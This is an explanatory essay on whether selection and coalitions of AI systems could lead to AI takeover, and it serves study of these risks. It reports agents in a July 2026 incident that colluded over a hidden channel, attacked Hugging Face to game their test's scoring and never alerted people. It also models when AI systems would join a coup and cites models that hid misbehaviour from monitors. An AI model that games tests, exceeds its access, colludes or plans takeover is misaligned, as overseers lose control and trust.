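*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection can change what AI agents do. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. All the prompts descended from a two-sentence original that told the model it was an assistant for an arithmetic service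 and should submit its answer with a tool.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the first market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the second, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a short chunk of text) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace each one, the experiment's software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". A third, neutral condition used no money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents were replaced by new ones, whose prompts were rewritten from those of other randomly chosen agents.

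The agents never learned the payment rules or their balances, got no feedback on their answers, and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either, so no agent could have planned to stay in business. Over ten runs of each condition, the averages changed as follows:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
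|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money, the agents wrote about half as much, and their accuracy collapsed even though nobody had put a price on accuracy. The changes in their prompts help explain why. In the first market, prompts came to include advice to work step by step and double-check. In the second, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another told the agent to show no reasoning. Language models do long multiplication much better when they write out their working, so prompts that saved tokens also caused mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Biologists call traits like these correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

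The neutral condition removes selection, the first term of the Price equation, so any steady trend must come from the rewriting. Accuracy rose there too, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), but it may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. Part of the rise to 94% in the first market may have the same cause, although accuracy there ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041). The collapse in the second market is more convincing, because selection had to overcome any such tendency.

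Selection in the second market was also severe. An agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens per answer to make a profit, and agents still averaged 160 in the last round. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

A population can optimize for something that none of its members is pursuing, and the process can ruin a trait that the market doesn't reward. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless answers to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks predicts. No power-seeking arose, but it hardly could have when the agents could only answer arithmetic questions. The agents also didn't interact, and they all used one model. The researchers adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction after a pilot. They concede that customers who can check answers would be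 unlikely to keep buying from agents that are right 10% of the time. The finding is more worrying for work that nobody checks. Real customers also usually care about both cost and accuracy, and the experiment didn't include a market that selected for both.

### Hendrycks and selfish traits

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes from these two premises that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

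Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival that tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents can do everything the first company's agents can, and can also break the law. They may rarely do so, but it will sometimes help them do better, and competitive pressure will lead other firms to copy the rival. One careful developer can't prevent this, because its agents would lose out to the others. Hendrycks also expects AI systems to take over the development of new AI systems, which would give people less control over what those systems are like. Since software can change in minutes, millions of generations of AI systems could pass within a human lifetime. He describes this story as speculative and far from certain.

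An AI system can be "selfish" in Hendrycks's sense without intending to benefit itself. A lion that kills a rival's cubs will mate sooner and leave more cubs of its own, so the behaviour spreads even though lions don't calculate their reproductive success. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at humans' expense. One of its examples is an AI system that helps people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder for humans to interpret.

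Under such a wide definition, selection quite plausibly favours selfish AI, but a spreadsheet that replaces bookkeepers also counts as selfish. Hendrycks also concludes that the most influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. This only follows if the traits that spread include indifference to people, and not only usefulness to whoever is paying. His example of the two companies supports this premise to some extent, since the agents that spread there are the ones willing to break the law. How far the example generalizes depends on how often such agents get caught and whether customers then drop them.

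### Domestic and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domestic animals. Survival of the fittest can produce a docile spaniel if breeders decide which dogs count as fit. Similarly, the people who decide which AI systems to keep mostly want helpful and obedient ones, so even ruthless competition between companies needn't favour a drive for dominance. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make highly intelligent AI systems very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

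In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning that evolvable AI may soon emerge. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, a long-running example of the second kind, is a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there although no one selected for them. But Tierra ran in a sealed environment, and its programs were nothing like language models.

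In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers the three authors' objections to the comparison with domestic animals. One objection is that nobody is in charge of the breeding, since anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights, and hobbyists, criminals and social media platforms will all select for different things. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners with different preferences bred today's crops and dogs without any central programme. He argues that this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one dangerous type. If criminals breed AI systems for crime, he adds, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions, as the harm from cigarettes comes from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit.

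This is a good answer to the claim that selection by many breeders is effectively blind, but it is less reassuring about the results. People who bred pugs for flat faces didn't want dogs that struggle to breathe, and no customer in Pilgrim's second market would have wanted wrong answers. We can predict a trait from breeders' intentions only if the breeders notice the trait and it affects which animals or agents they keep.

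Müller and his co-authors also object that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which affects whether people can control them, while people breed animals for traits like fur and milk, which don't. Boudry points to chess programs, which are now far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. But chess programs consider nothing outside the board, as Müller and Cannon noted of Go programs. Chess programs show that a system can be skilled without wanting dominance, but not that people could control a more general system that did want it.

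Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems get more complex, breeders can judge them only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders, too, knew nothing about genetics for thousands of years. He also doubts that language models can be deceptive in the biological sense, because whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies.

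That last claim seems too strong. Boudry says that AI companies retrain models when they find deceptive behaviour, and select against it in later releases. If so, a model whose deception goes unnoticed is more likely to have similar successors than one whose deception the company finds. The model needn't have any interest in the outcome. The agents in Pilgrim's markets had none, but their answers still determined whose prompts survived.

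### Whether selection needs drives

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that AI systems will behave like evolved creatures. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or they die, so natural selection gave them internal preferences that stand in for selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, and so avoids dying of poison. Language models produce outputs for people and get their goals from users' prompts. Because they don't maintain themselves, Heylighen thinks they have no motive to preserve themselves, dominate anyone or compete for resources.

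Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, because he thinks real-world conditions can interact in far too many ways for any physically possible computer to calculate a realistic utility function. This is a reasonable objection to a perfect maximizer, but people can't calculate their utility exactly either, and they still save money and avoid danger.

Heylighen's account of motives describes today's models as individuals, so it leaves open what selection could do to a population. The office agents in the Friday example have no drive to survive, but the trait that keeps them running still spreads. His explanation of bitter tastes also suggests how selection could eventually produce real drives. If agents had to earn their own computing time to keep running, those with an internal preference for keeping that time might well outlast the others. For now, companies pay for the computers,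 so a model can keep running without such a preference.

### When selection favours helping people

Two papers from November 2026 model the conditions under which selection makes AI systems behave well. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider copies of one agent that must each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations the environment rewards every copy that completes the task, and in the other 20% it rewards every copy that follows the rule. Only the rewarded copies reproduce.

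If every copy always completes the task, each has an 80% chance of success, but the line dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though an individual copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The best strategy for the line therefore differs from the best strategy for any one copy, much as an investor may do better over many years by not putting all their money into the likeliest winner.

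In this model, selection favours good conduct only as often as the environment rewards it. An agent that learns from human rewards can come to match them, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization. Later training that rewards only finished tasks gradually undoes this. The exact split between good and bad conduct depends on strong assumptions, especially that copies making the wrong choice leave no descendants. The experiments used small neural networks, so it is unclear whether language models would behave the same way.

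*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) extends the idea to two populations, one of humans and one of AI systems. Some copies of an AI system are "aligned", meaning they spend part of their resources on helping people. The others are "self-directed" and spend everything on making more copies. If all AI systems benefit equally when people prosper, selection favours the self-directed ones, which benefit without spending resources on helping people. But copies of one system share weights and infrastructure, so they may all fail at once. If people then restore the copies that helped them, alignment acts as insurance against such a failure.

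In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.5 in nine generations out of ten. In the tenth, a shared failure stops every copy, and people restore the aligned copies but not the self-directed ones. A line made up entirely of self-directed copies therefore dies out at the first failure. In the long run, an entirely aligned line grows by about 44% per generation, but a line that is 40% aligned does best, growing by about 55%.

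The insurance loses its value if self-directed copies recover too. With these numbers, selection favours no alignment at all once about 31% of them come back after each failure. This holds whether they come back because people can't tell the two kinds apart or because the AI systems have learned to restart themselves. Lo and Zhao find thresholds for both cases in the full model. They also expect people to become less willing to check on AI systems, because the burden of checking falls on whoever does it while everyone shares the benefit. Even if selection favours some alignment, it may be too little for humans to survive.

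In the model, penalties for self-directed behaviour make AI systems comply only within a certain range of severity. If penalties are too weak, selection still favours self-directed behaviour, and if they are too strong, selection favours copies that merely appear to comply or that evade control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it.

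These conclusions all come from equations about very simple agents with two possible behaviours. The insurance argument also assumes that people reward individual copies. A company recovering from an outage would more likely restart every copy of a model, helpful or not, and the insurance would then have to work between competing models.

### Who controls copying

Much of this dispute depends on who decides which AI systems get copied. Hendrycks expects people to lose control of that decision through competition, while Boudry and Friederich think people still have it. Müller and colleagues think people could soon lose it. They cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that such copying isn't evolution yet, but say it would make uncontrolled evolution possible.

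Selection among AI systems might be hard to stop once it began. Müller and his co-authors compare imperfect containment to the overuse of antibiotics, which leaves resistant bacteria to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. He points to computer viruses, which defenders have fought for decades without a truly catastrophic outbreak, and adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Neither precedent is very strong, since no virus or parasite so far has been able to study its opponents and plan against them. His better argument is that feral AI systems would face well-behaved AI systems working for the defenders.

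Boudry and his critics both want to keep self-replicating agents from being released. The press release on the April paper goes further and calls for absolute, centralized human control over AI reproduction, which would be hard to reconcile with publishing model weights. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators would first need a way to measure whether a deployment has become evolvable enough to require such controls.

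Human control can be partial in many ways. A manager might let a program choose which agents to renew, based on sales figures that nobody reads. An AI system might also write the prompts or training data for its successor while a person approves the release. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Kenneth Harris, 2026) models a population in which AI systems design their own descendants, so variation is strongly directed instead of random. Boudry and Friederich's argument about intelligent designers doesn't clearly apply to that case, because the designers might no longer have human purposes.

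Human control over copying also doesn't guarantee a good result. Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the rules that decided which prompts survived, and one of their two markets still produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. The people in charge have to know which traits they are rewarding, including any that come with a trait they want.

### How selection differs from instrumental convergence

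Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) describes selection as a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and instrumental convergence as a theory based on contested assumptions. The argument from selection does require fewer assumptions about the members of a population, which don't have to be coherent, understand their situation, or have goals at all. But it also supports more limited conclusions.

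The conclusion about survival holds up best when selection replaces planning, but it applies to types of agent rather than individual copies. A planner has reason to keep itself running, whereas selection may favour agents that finish quickly and shut themselves down, if customers like them and start new copies every day.

The premise that AI systems will gather resources carries over to selection only where having more resources leads to more copies. In Pilgrim's second market, selection reduced resource use because customers in effect rewarded thrift. Selection would increase resource use where a larger budget produces more visible results. Instrumental convergence is more general, since extra resources help with most goals regardless of what the market rewards.

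A planner also has reason to protect its current goals from change. Selection has no direct equivalent, because a population can replace all its traits and still succeed. Accurate copying may preserve a trait for a long time, but nothing in the population works to protect it.

Selection falls furthest short of planning in strategy. A planner that expects to be stronger next year can behave well until then. Selection can't prepare a population for an opportunity that has never come up, because there are no past successes to copy. It can still produce something that looks like concealment if people run many rounds of tests and keep the variants whose misbehavior the tests miss. But a population can deliberately wait for the right moment to seize power only if some of its members are planners and can act together.

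Planning and selection therefore call for different remedies. Stopping a planner from gathering power requires changing its goals or giving it reasons to act otherwise, so it matters whether the planner knows about a penalty. Under selection, a penalty can work even if no agent knows about it, as the fines for wrong answers did. But correcting one agent achieves little if customers prefer its rivals, as in the example of the ten farms. Changing the population requires changing what people pay for and copy, or correcting every new copy by enough to outweigh selection, as the vendors did in the refund example.

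Selection and planning can also reinforce each other. Thorstad doubts that many AI systems will pursue power to a catastrophic extent, and he may be right about the systems that developers first release. But if 1% of those systems did, and were copied 5% more often than the rest as a result, they would make up half the population after about 94 generations. If people noticed the trait and copied those systems 5% less often, it would become rarer instead.

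## Decisive strategic advantage held by a coalition

Selection may make power-seeking AI systems common, but those systems could still be weak. The classic argument also requires that something gain a decisive strategic advantage, and Bostrom mostly had a single project or machine in mind. Where many systems have similar abilities, perhaps none of them could defeat everyone else alone, but several together might.

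### How a single project could win

Bostrom's case depends on the gap between the leading AI project and its nearest rival. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the relevant chapter of his book, reports that leading technology projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest followers. Such a lead matters little if AI takes decades to go from human level to far beyond it, but if it takes weeks, the leader may finish before its rival has started. If progress accelerates as systems improve, even a rival that is already improving quickly could be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

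Bostrom thinks an AI system would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive strategic advantage. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) explains that human organizations may hold back because they are content with limited gains, unsure what would happen, or unable to coordinate their own members. A single AI system might have none of these problems, but a coalition of AI systems would again face the problem of coordination. According to the paper, the first superintelligence might not get far enough ahead to gain such an advantage, so several might end up competing.

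In a reply to Bostrom included in Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small group with a technological lead still does less research than the rest of the world, so the world normally overtakes it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Inventors also tend to sell what they invent, because a technology earns more when more people use it. In wartime they may keep it secret, but countries then form alliances and share technology within them, until at most a handful of factions remain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly suggests that very advanced AI might defeat rivals who have today's AI, but not rivals whose AI is only slightly behind.

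### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed for the sake of argument that Christiano is right that change will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI system would become able to take over the world.

He thinks that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology would sometimes have been enough for one country to conquer all the others. He admits he is no historian, but guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should have the same effect.

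A project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. Suppose ten projects each discover ten ideas a year, and all but one publish everything they find. After a year, the secretive project can use all 100 ideas, despite doing only a tenth of the research, while the others can use only the 90 public ones. Kokotajlo expected leaks to remain about as common as they are now, which would give spies little time to catch up. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

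In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. After three years, the secretive project in the example is 30 ideas ahead. The others gain 90 ideas a year, so they need four months to reach where it is now. If everyone then starts working ten times as fast, they need only 12 days. The speedup also brings the project no closer to conquering the world, which would take a lead of 2,700 ideas, equal to 30 years at the old pace or 3 years at the new one.

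Kokotajlo still thinks that one company could get far enough ahead if it did about 30% of the important research at the start. He also says that small organizations often gain control of large ones from within. For example, a company's AI systems might take over the company, which might then take over a government by lobbying. In the comments on his review, he describes the scenario as a coup, in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to defect and form a new coalition.

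His 2019 post had already addressed the objection that rivals would unite against a leader. He replied that a successful coalition is in effect another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage. He was thinking of people who share research, but the argument also applies to AI systems that pool their power. The members of a winning coalition would not have to become one mind. Bostrom points out in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

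### Carlsmith's four types

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could be able to disempower humanity:

| Type of advantage | What it means | What has to happen for disaster | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each agent |
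| Coordination | A set of AI agents could take over together and is able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid than a unilateral advantage, but people could rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, or stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Nearly all humans would lose power if a set of agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | All of them do so within that period | Harder still, because stopping the agents from coordinating isn't enough |
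| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | All of them do so within that longer period | Easier to avoid than the short-term type, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

Which type of advantage applies depends on how one counts agents. Carlsmith roughly treats AI instances as one agent if they work towards the same outcomes in the world and have a common origin, for example because they are copies of one model or successors that it trained to have its goals. Copies that each aim for their own survival count as different agents, as do systems from different companies that happen to have the same goal. By this count, a directed team of copies with one goal could have a unilateral advantage, however many copies there are. A bargaining coalition could only have a coordination advantage, and a competitive population could only have one of the two correlation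 types.

In Carlsmith's example of correlation, an agent escapes from an AI company, copies itself onto servers in one country and starts gathering power. Later, another agent does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first escape. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, humans could end up powerless even though the agents never cooperated. The agents might even be fighting each other. People may have time to recover between escapes that are six months apart, but perhaps not between escapes that are only days apart.

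Carlsmith suggests two ways many agents might seize power within a short period without a plan, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. A war or natural disaster could weaken human institutions and suddenly make grabbing power worthwhile for many agents. Or one agent could make a visible attempt, and others could join because they wanted a share of the spoils or feared that its failure would make people more careful. In the second case, the agents would form a coalition after the fighting had started, without having communicated earlier.

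The types describe what agents could do if they tried, so none of them implies that a takeover will happen. The boundaries between types are also less sharp than in the table, because an attempt has some probability of success. Carlsmith points out that successive systems may have better and better chances, with no single moment at which one "gets" an advantage.

### How restraint could create a coalition

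Carlsmith wants people to ensure that no single agent can ever take over. But once AI agents are much more capable than people, restraining one of them may require other AI agents. A company might need a superintelligent security agent to keep out a superintelligent hacker. If people can't understand what an AI assistant is doing, they may need another AI agent to supervise it. And a country whose neighbour has an army run by AI may want an AI-run army of its own.

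Each of these agents limits what the others can do. But together they run the networks, check the work and command the armies, so their combined power could exceed everything that people could still bring against them. Preventing unilateral advantages in this way may therefore create a coordination advantage. Carlsmith thinks this is likely, though not certain, if AI development continues unabated. People might instead rely on tools that have no goals, or on technology whose safety they can verify themselves. In some areas, defence may also be so much easier than attack that people need less help from AI agents.

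Carlsmith admits a gap in the argument. Agents that restrain one another may be unable to coordinate, since that may require private channels they don't have. Suppose a bank uses one AI agent to propose payments and another to approve or block them. If the approving agent sees only the payments and can't write back, the two have no obvious way to agree on a plan.

The gap could be narrower in practice. The approving agent can help with a theft by not blocking it, so the agents wouldn't need to exchange much information. Each would still have to guess what the other intended, though. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat smarter than people. He doubts it would work against highly superintelligent ones, especially if people can't understand the settings in which those systems interact.

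Some groups of people already have a coordination advantage. A country's soldiers could presumably seize it if they all agreed to, yet people in most countries don't live in constant fear of this. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort depends on such groups having decent values and how much depends on other things. If other things matter, such as the difficulty of organizing a conspiracy, we have to ask whether they would also constrain AI systems.

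### When joining pays

Suppose five AI systems each hold 15% of the power that would matter in a struggle for control, and humans hold the remaining 25%. Winning requires more than half. No system can win alone, and three together hold only 45%, but any four hold 60%.

If a takeover succeeds, it is worth 1 to each member. If it fails, it costs each member 4, perhaps because people shut the system down and undo its work. Staying out is worth 0. With a probability of success *p*, the value of joining is:

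*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4

Joining is therefore worthwhile only when success is more than 80% likely. In general, if a member gains *G* from success and loses *L* from failure, the threshold is *L* / (*G* + *L*). So a coalition powerful enough to win may never form, because its potential members aren't confident enough of success.

The threshold also depends on what happens to a system that stays out. If its owner is about to replace it, and it values that at −2, it will join when 5*p* − 4 is greater than −2, or when success is more than 40% likely. Systems with little to lose are therefore more willing to join a coup, although the threat of punishment if it fails makes them more cautious.

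A coalition's power is not simply the sum of these percentages. Four systems that all specialize in advertising might achieve little together, while a system that controls a power grid could matter far more than another system with the same share.

### Four obstacles

Trust is the most obvious obstacle. A member of a four-system coalition needs all three partners to do their part. If each does so with probability *q*, independently of the others, the attempt succeeds with probability *q*³. This exceeds 80% only if *q* is above about 93%. The coalition could recruit the fifth system as a spare, so the attempt would still succeed if one partner backed out. If success is still worth 1 to each member, *q* then needs to be only about 79%.

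The four systems also have to trust each other after they defeat everyone else, because any three of them could then turn on the fourth. A system that expects this will value success at less than 1, which raises its threshold.

The members also have to divide the gains. Suppose success is worth 4 in total and the four members plan to take 1 each. The system they left out could offer to replace any one of them and accept only 0.7, which would leave 1.1 for each of the other three. The dropped system could then make a similar offer. In this example no division is stable, because some group of four could always do better by changing it. The bargaining could go on indefinitely unless the systems can bind themselves to a deal.

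People may also detect the plan. If each member has an independent 5% chance of giving it away, four members keep the secret with a probability of about 81%, just above the threshold. Adding the spare member lowers this to about 77%, so even five systems that trusted one another completely would not go ahead. A larger coalition copes better with unreliable members but is harder to hide. If each of four members has a 5% chance of exposing the plan and is 95% confident in each of its three partners, the overall chance of success is only about 70%.

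Finally, each system has a reason to let the others commit first. Suppose four systems commit openly, one after another. Ignoring the risk of detection, the first needs to be about 93% sure that each of the other three will join. The second needs to be about 89% sure of each of the remaining two, and the third needs to be 80% sure of the last. The last system doesn't face this risk, because it has already seen the others commit. Even proposing a takeover is dangerous, since the system that receives the proposal may report it.

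### What could make coordination easier for AI systems

Some of these obstacles depend on the members having different aims, which AI systems may not have. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith leaves open whether AI systems with different values could easily coordinate on a takeover, but notes that misaligned systems might have similar values by default. If they did, they would have less need to divide the gains and less reason to betray one another. A system could even work towards a takeover by a future AI system without first ensuring that the future system shared its goals.

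Copies might also predict each other. The 93% figure applies only if each partner decides independently. If all four members are copies that always decide alike, a copy that chooses to join can be almost certain that the others will too. Some writers go further and imagine systems coordinating without communication, by reasoning about what similar systems would do. Carlsmith regards these ideas as speculative and thinks anyone whose worry depends on them should say so.

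Evolution among copies could strengthen their loyalty. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers software that imitates human brains closely enough to do nearly all human work. It argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The risk of failure would hardly deter such copies, because they don't mind losing their own share or being shut down. The argument is about emulated brains and may or may not apply to other kinds of AI.

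Even systems with different goals could reduce distrust by inspecting one another. By merging, as Ngo's commenter proposed, they could also settle in advance how to divide the gains. They might bargain and act so fast that people would have little time to respond.

Similarity between copies could also help human defenders, because they can study one copy to learn about the others. For example, they might send it a fake invitation to conspire and see whether it reports the invitation.

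One reader of Carlsmith's essay on the four types objected that this sort of reasoning is unreliable. The reader argued that someone in the 1950s might have been alarmed to hear that everyone would depend on an AI assistant in their phone, yet nobody now worries that copies of Siri will conspire to give us all wrong directions. The reader thought that only careful study of real systems could show what AI agents will do, and there is now at least one large case to study.

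### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board. In less than a week they sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

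The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and had not set out to gain power. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they were looking for another way to pass.

More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. About ten hours after that message, an agent arrived that became a central coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of those posted on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. No person had appointed it, and most assignments came from other agents, so the group was partly centralized but had no single planner.

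Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run risky experiments. One agent promised to take part but then tried to delay. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent's task was already lost and that the results would help hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have gone ahead reluctantly.

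The agents also invented rules that let them claim ownership of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. When the agent in charge of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected. The missing agent later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent asked whether it could email a stranger to request access to some data. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first complied.

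At other times coordination broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence for consent. Another reacted angrily when someone changed shared work after it had asked everyone to wait. Agents sometimes confused one another's names, and one triggered an unwanted action by accidentally posing as another. Some responded by signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them, but at least one trusted a signature without checking it.

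The risk of detection or betrayal did little to deter the agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found only one that decided not to take part. They searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, but none in which an agent did so. An agent conspiring with partners like these would have little reason to fear that they would report it.

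The incident also bears on the gap in Carlsmith's argument, because OpenAI had tried to deny the agents any means of communication and they found one within hours. Agents may therefore be able to coordinate even when nobody has given them a channel. But these agents weren't supervising or restraining one another, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never joined the board.

The investigation itself shows how people can come to depend on AI agents to oversee other agents. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models known to have taken part in the attack. They didn't notice these agents lying, but said they couldn't rule it out. They also warned that the agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attackers were.

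The incident has other serious limits as evidence about coalitions. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from peers as instructions. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence about near-copies than about systems from competing companies.

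The agents also shared the goal of passing a test. One agent's success took nothing from another, so they had no gains to divide and little reason to betray each other. An agent that thought its own task was hopeless also had almost nothing to lose. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth −0.1, joining is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 9%. Systems trying to take power would have much more to lose, and if their goals differed, they would also have reason to fight over the gains.

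## Whether rival AI systems would check one another

The agents in the July 2026 incident cooperated easily, but nearly all of them were copies of one model with the same aim. AI systems that different companies build for different customers might get in each other's way instead. If one of them tried to seize power, the others would stand to lose, so they might report it or fight it, and people wouldn't have to defeat it alone. This is the strongest reason to think that the classic argument weakens when many systems do the optimizing.

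### Drexler's services model

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can get superhuman work from AI without building a superhuman agent. In his model, general intelligence belongs to a large collection of services that each do one kind of task. One of his main examples is translation. A system that translates chemistry textbooks and court records superbly needs to know a lot about chemistry and law. But its task is only to turn one text into another, and planning for next year doesn't help with that. If its developers reward quality and penalize wasted computation, training will push it to use all its computation for the translation.

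Some of the services build new services. One might interpret a customer's request, another might propose designs, and others might test the product and monitor it in use. AI could therefore repeatedly speed up AI research, as in the classic story of the self-improving machine, without any system rewriting itself.

Drexler gives several reasons why these services wouldn't amount to one agent. Some services compete with or criticize others, so a customer who distrusts one can consult its competitor, which wouldn't be possible if the two were a single entity. A service that is a fixed function, always giving the same output for the same input, also can't adapt its behaviour to suit another system's plans.

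The model also changes what an AI system would need to win. Bostrom says that an agent has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking or strategy if it is substantially better in that area than the rest of civilization combined. Drexler points out that a system could be far better than any human hacker and still lack this superpower, because others might have equally good systems. He imagines a world that uses advanced AI services to simulate attacks and then builds defences before any dangerous agent exists. He thinks such a world could coexist with superintelligent agents that don't share its values.

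This would require effective surveillance of physical threats and enough force to stop them, and Drexler does not say how rival governments would come to accept that. He also warns that services could unintentionally give rise to dangerous agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his update of the report, he concedes that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He expects people to build them, although he still thinks they would add little value. AI companies now run thousands of such agents, so his model works better as a description of what people could choose than as a forecast.

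### Why diverse systems might fail to collude

Rivals can't check one another if they collude. Drexler's report addresses this too, and he republished the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He assumes that any of the systems might lie, and asks what would make lying together a losing strategy. He contrasts two sets of conditions:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
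|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even when some refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision is separate and they see little |
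| They all know these facts about their situation | They lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler thinks good engineering tends to produce the conditions on the right anyway. Suppose a city needs a new power grid. Several AI systems compete to propose plans, and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan with advice from other systems, specialized agents carry it out, and separate systems monitor the budget and schedule. A system that hid a backdoor in its plan would need every critic to miss it or keep quiet. If ten critics each had an independent 30% chance of reporting the backdoor, there would be a 97% chance that at least one reported it.

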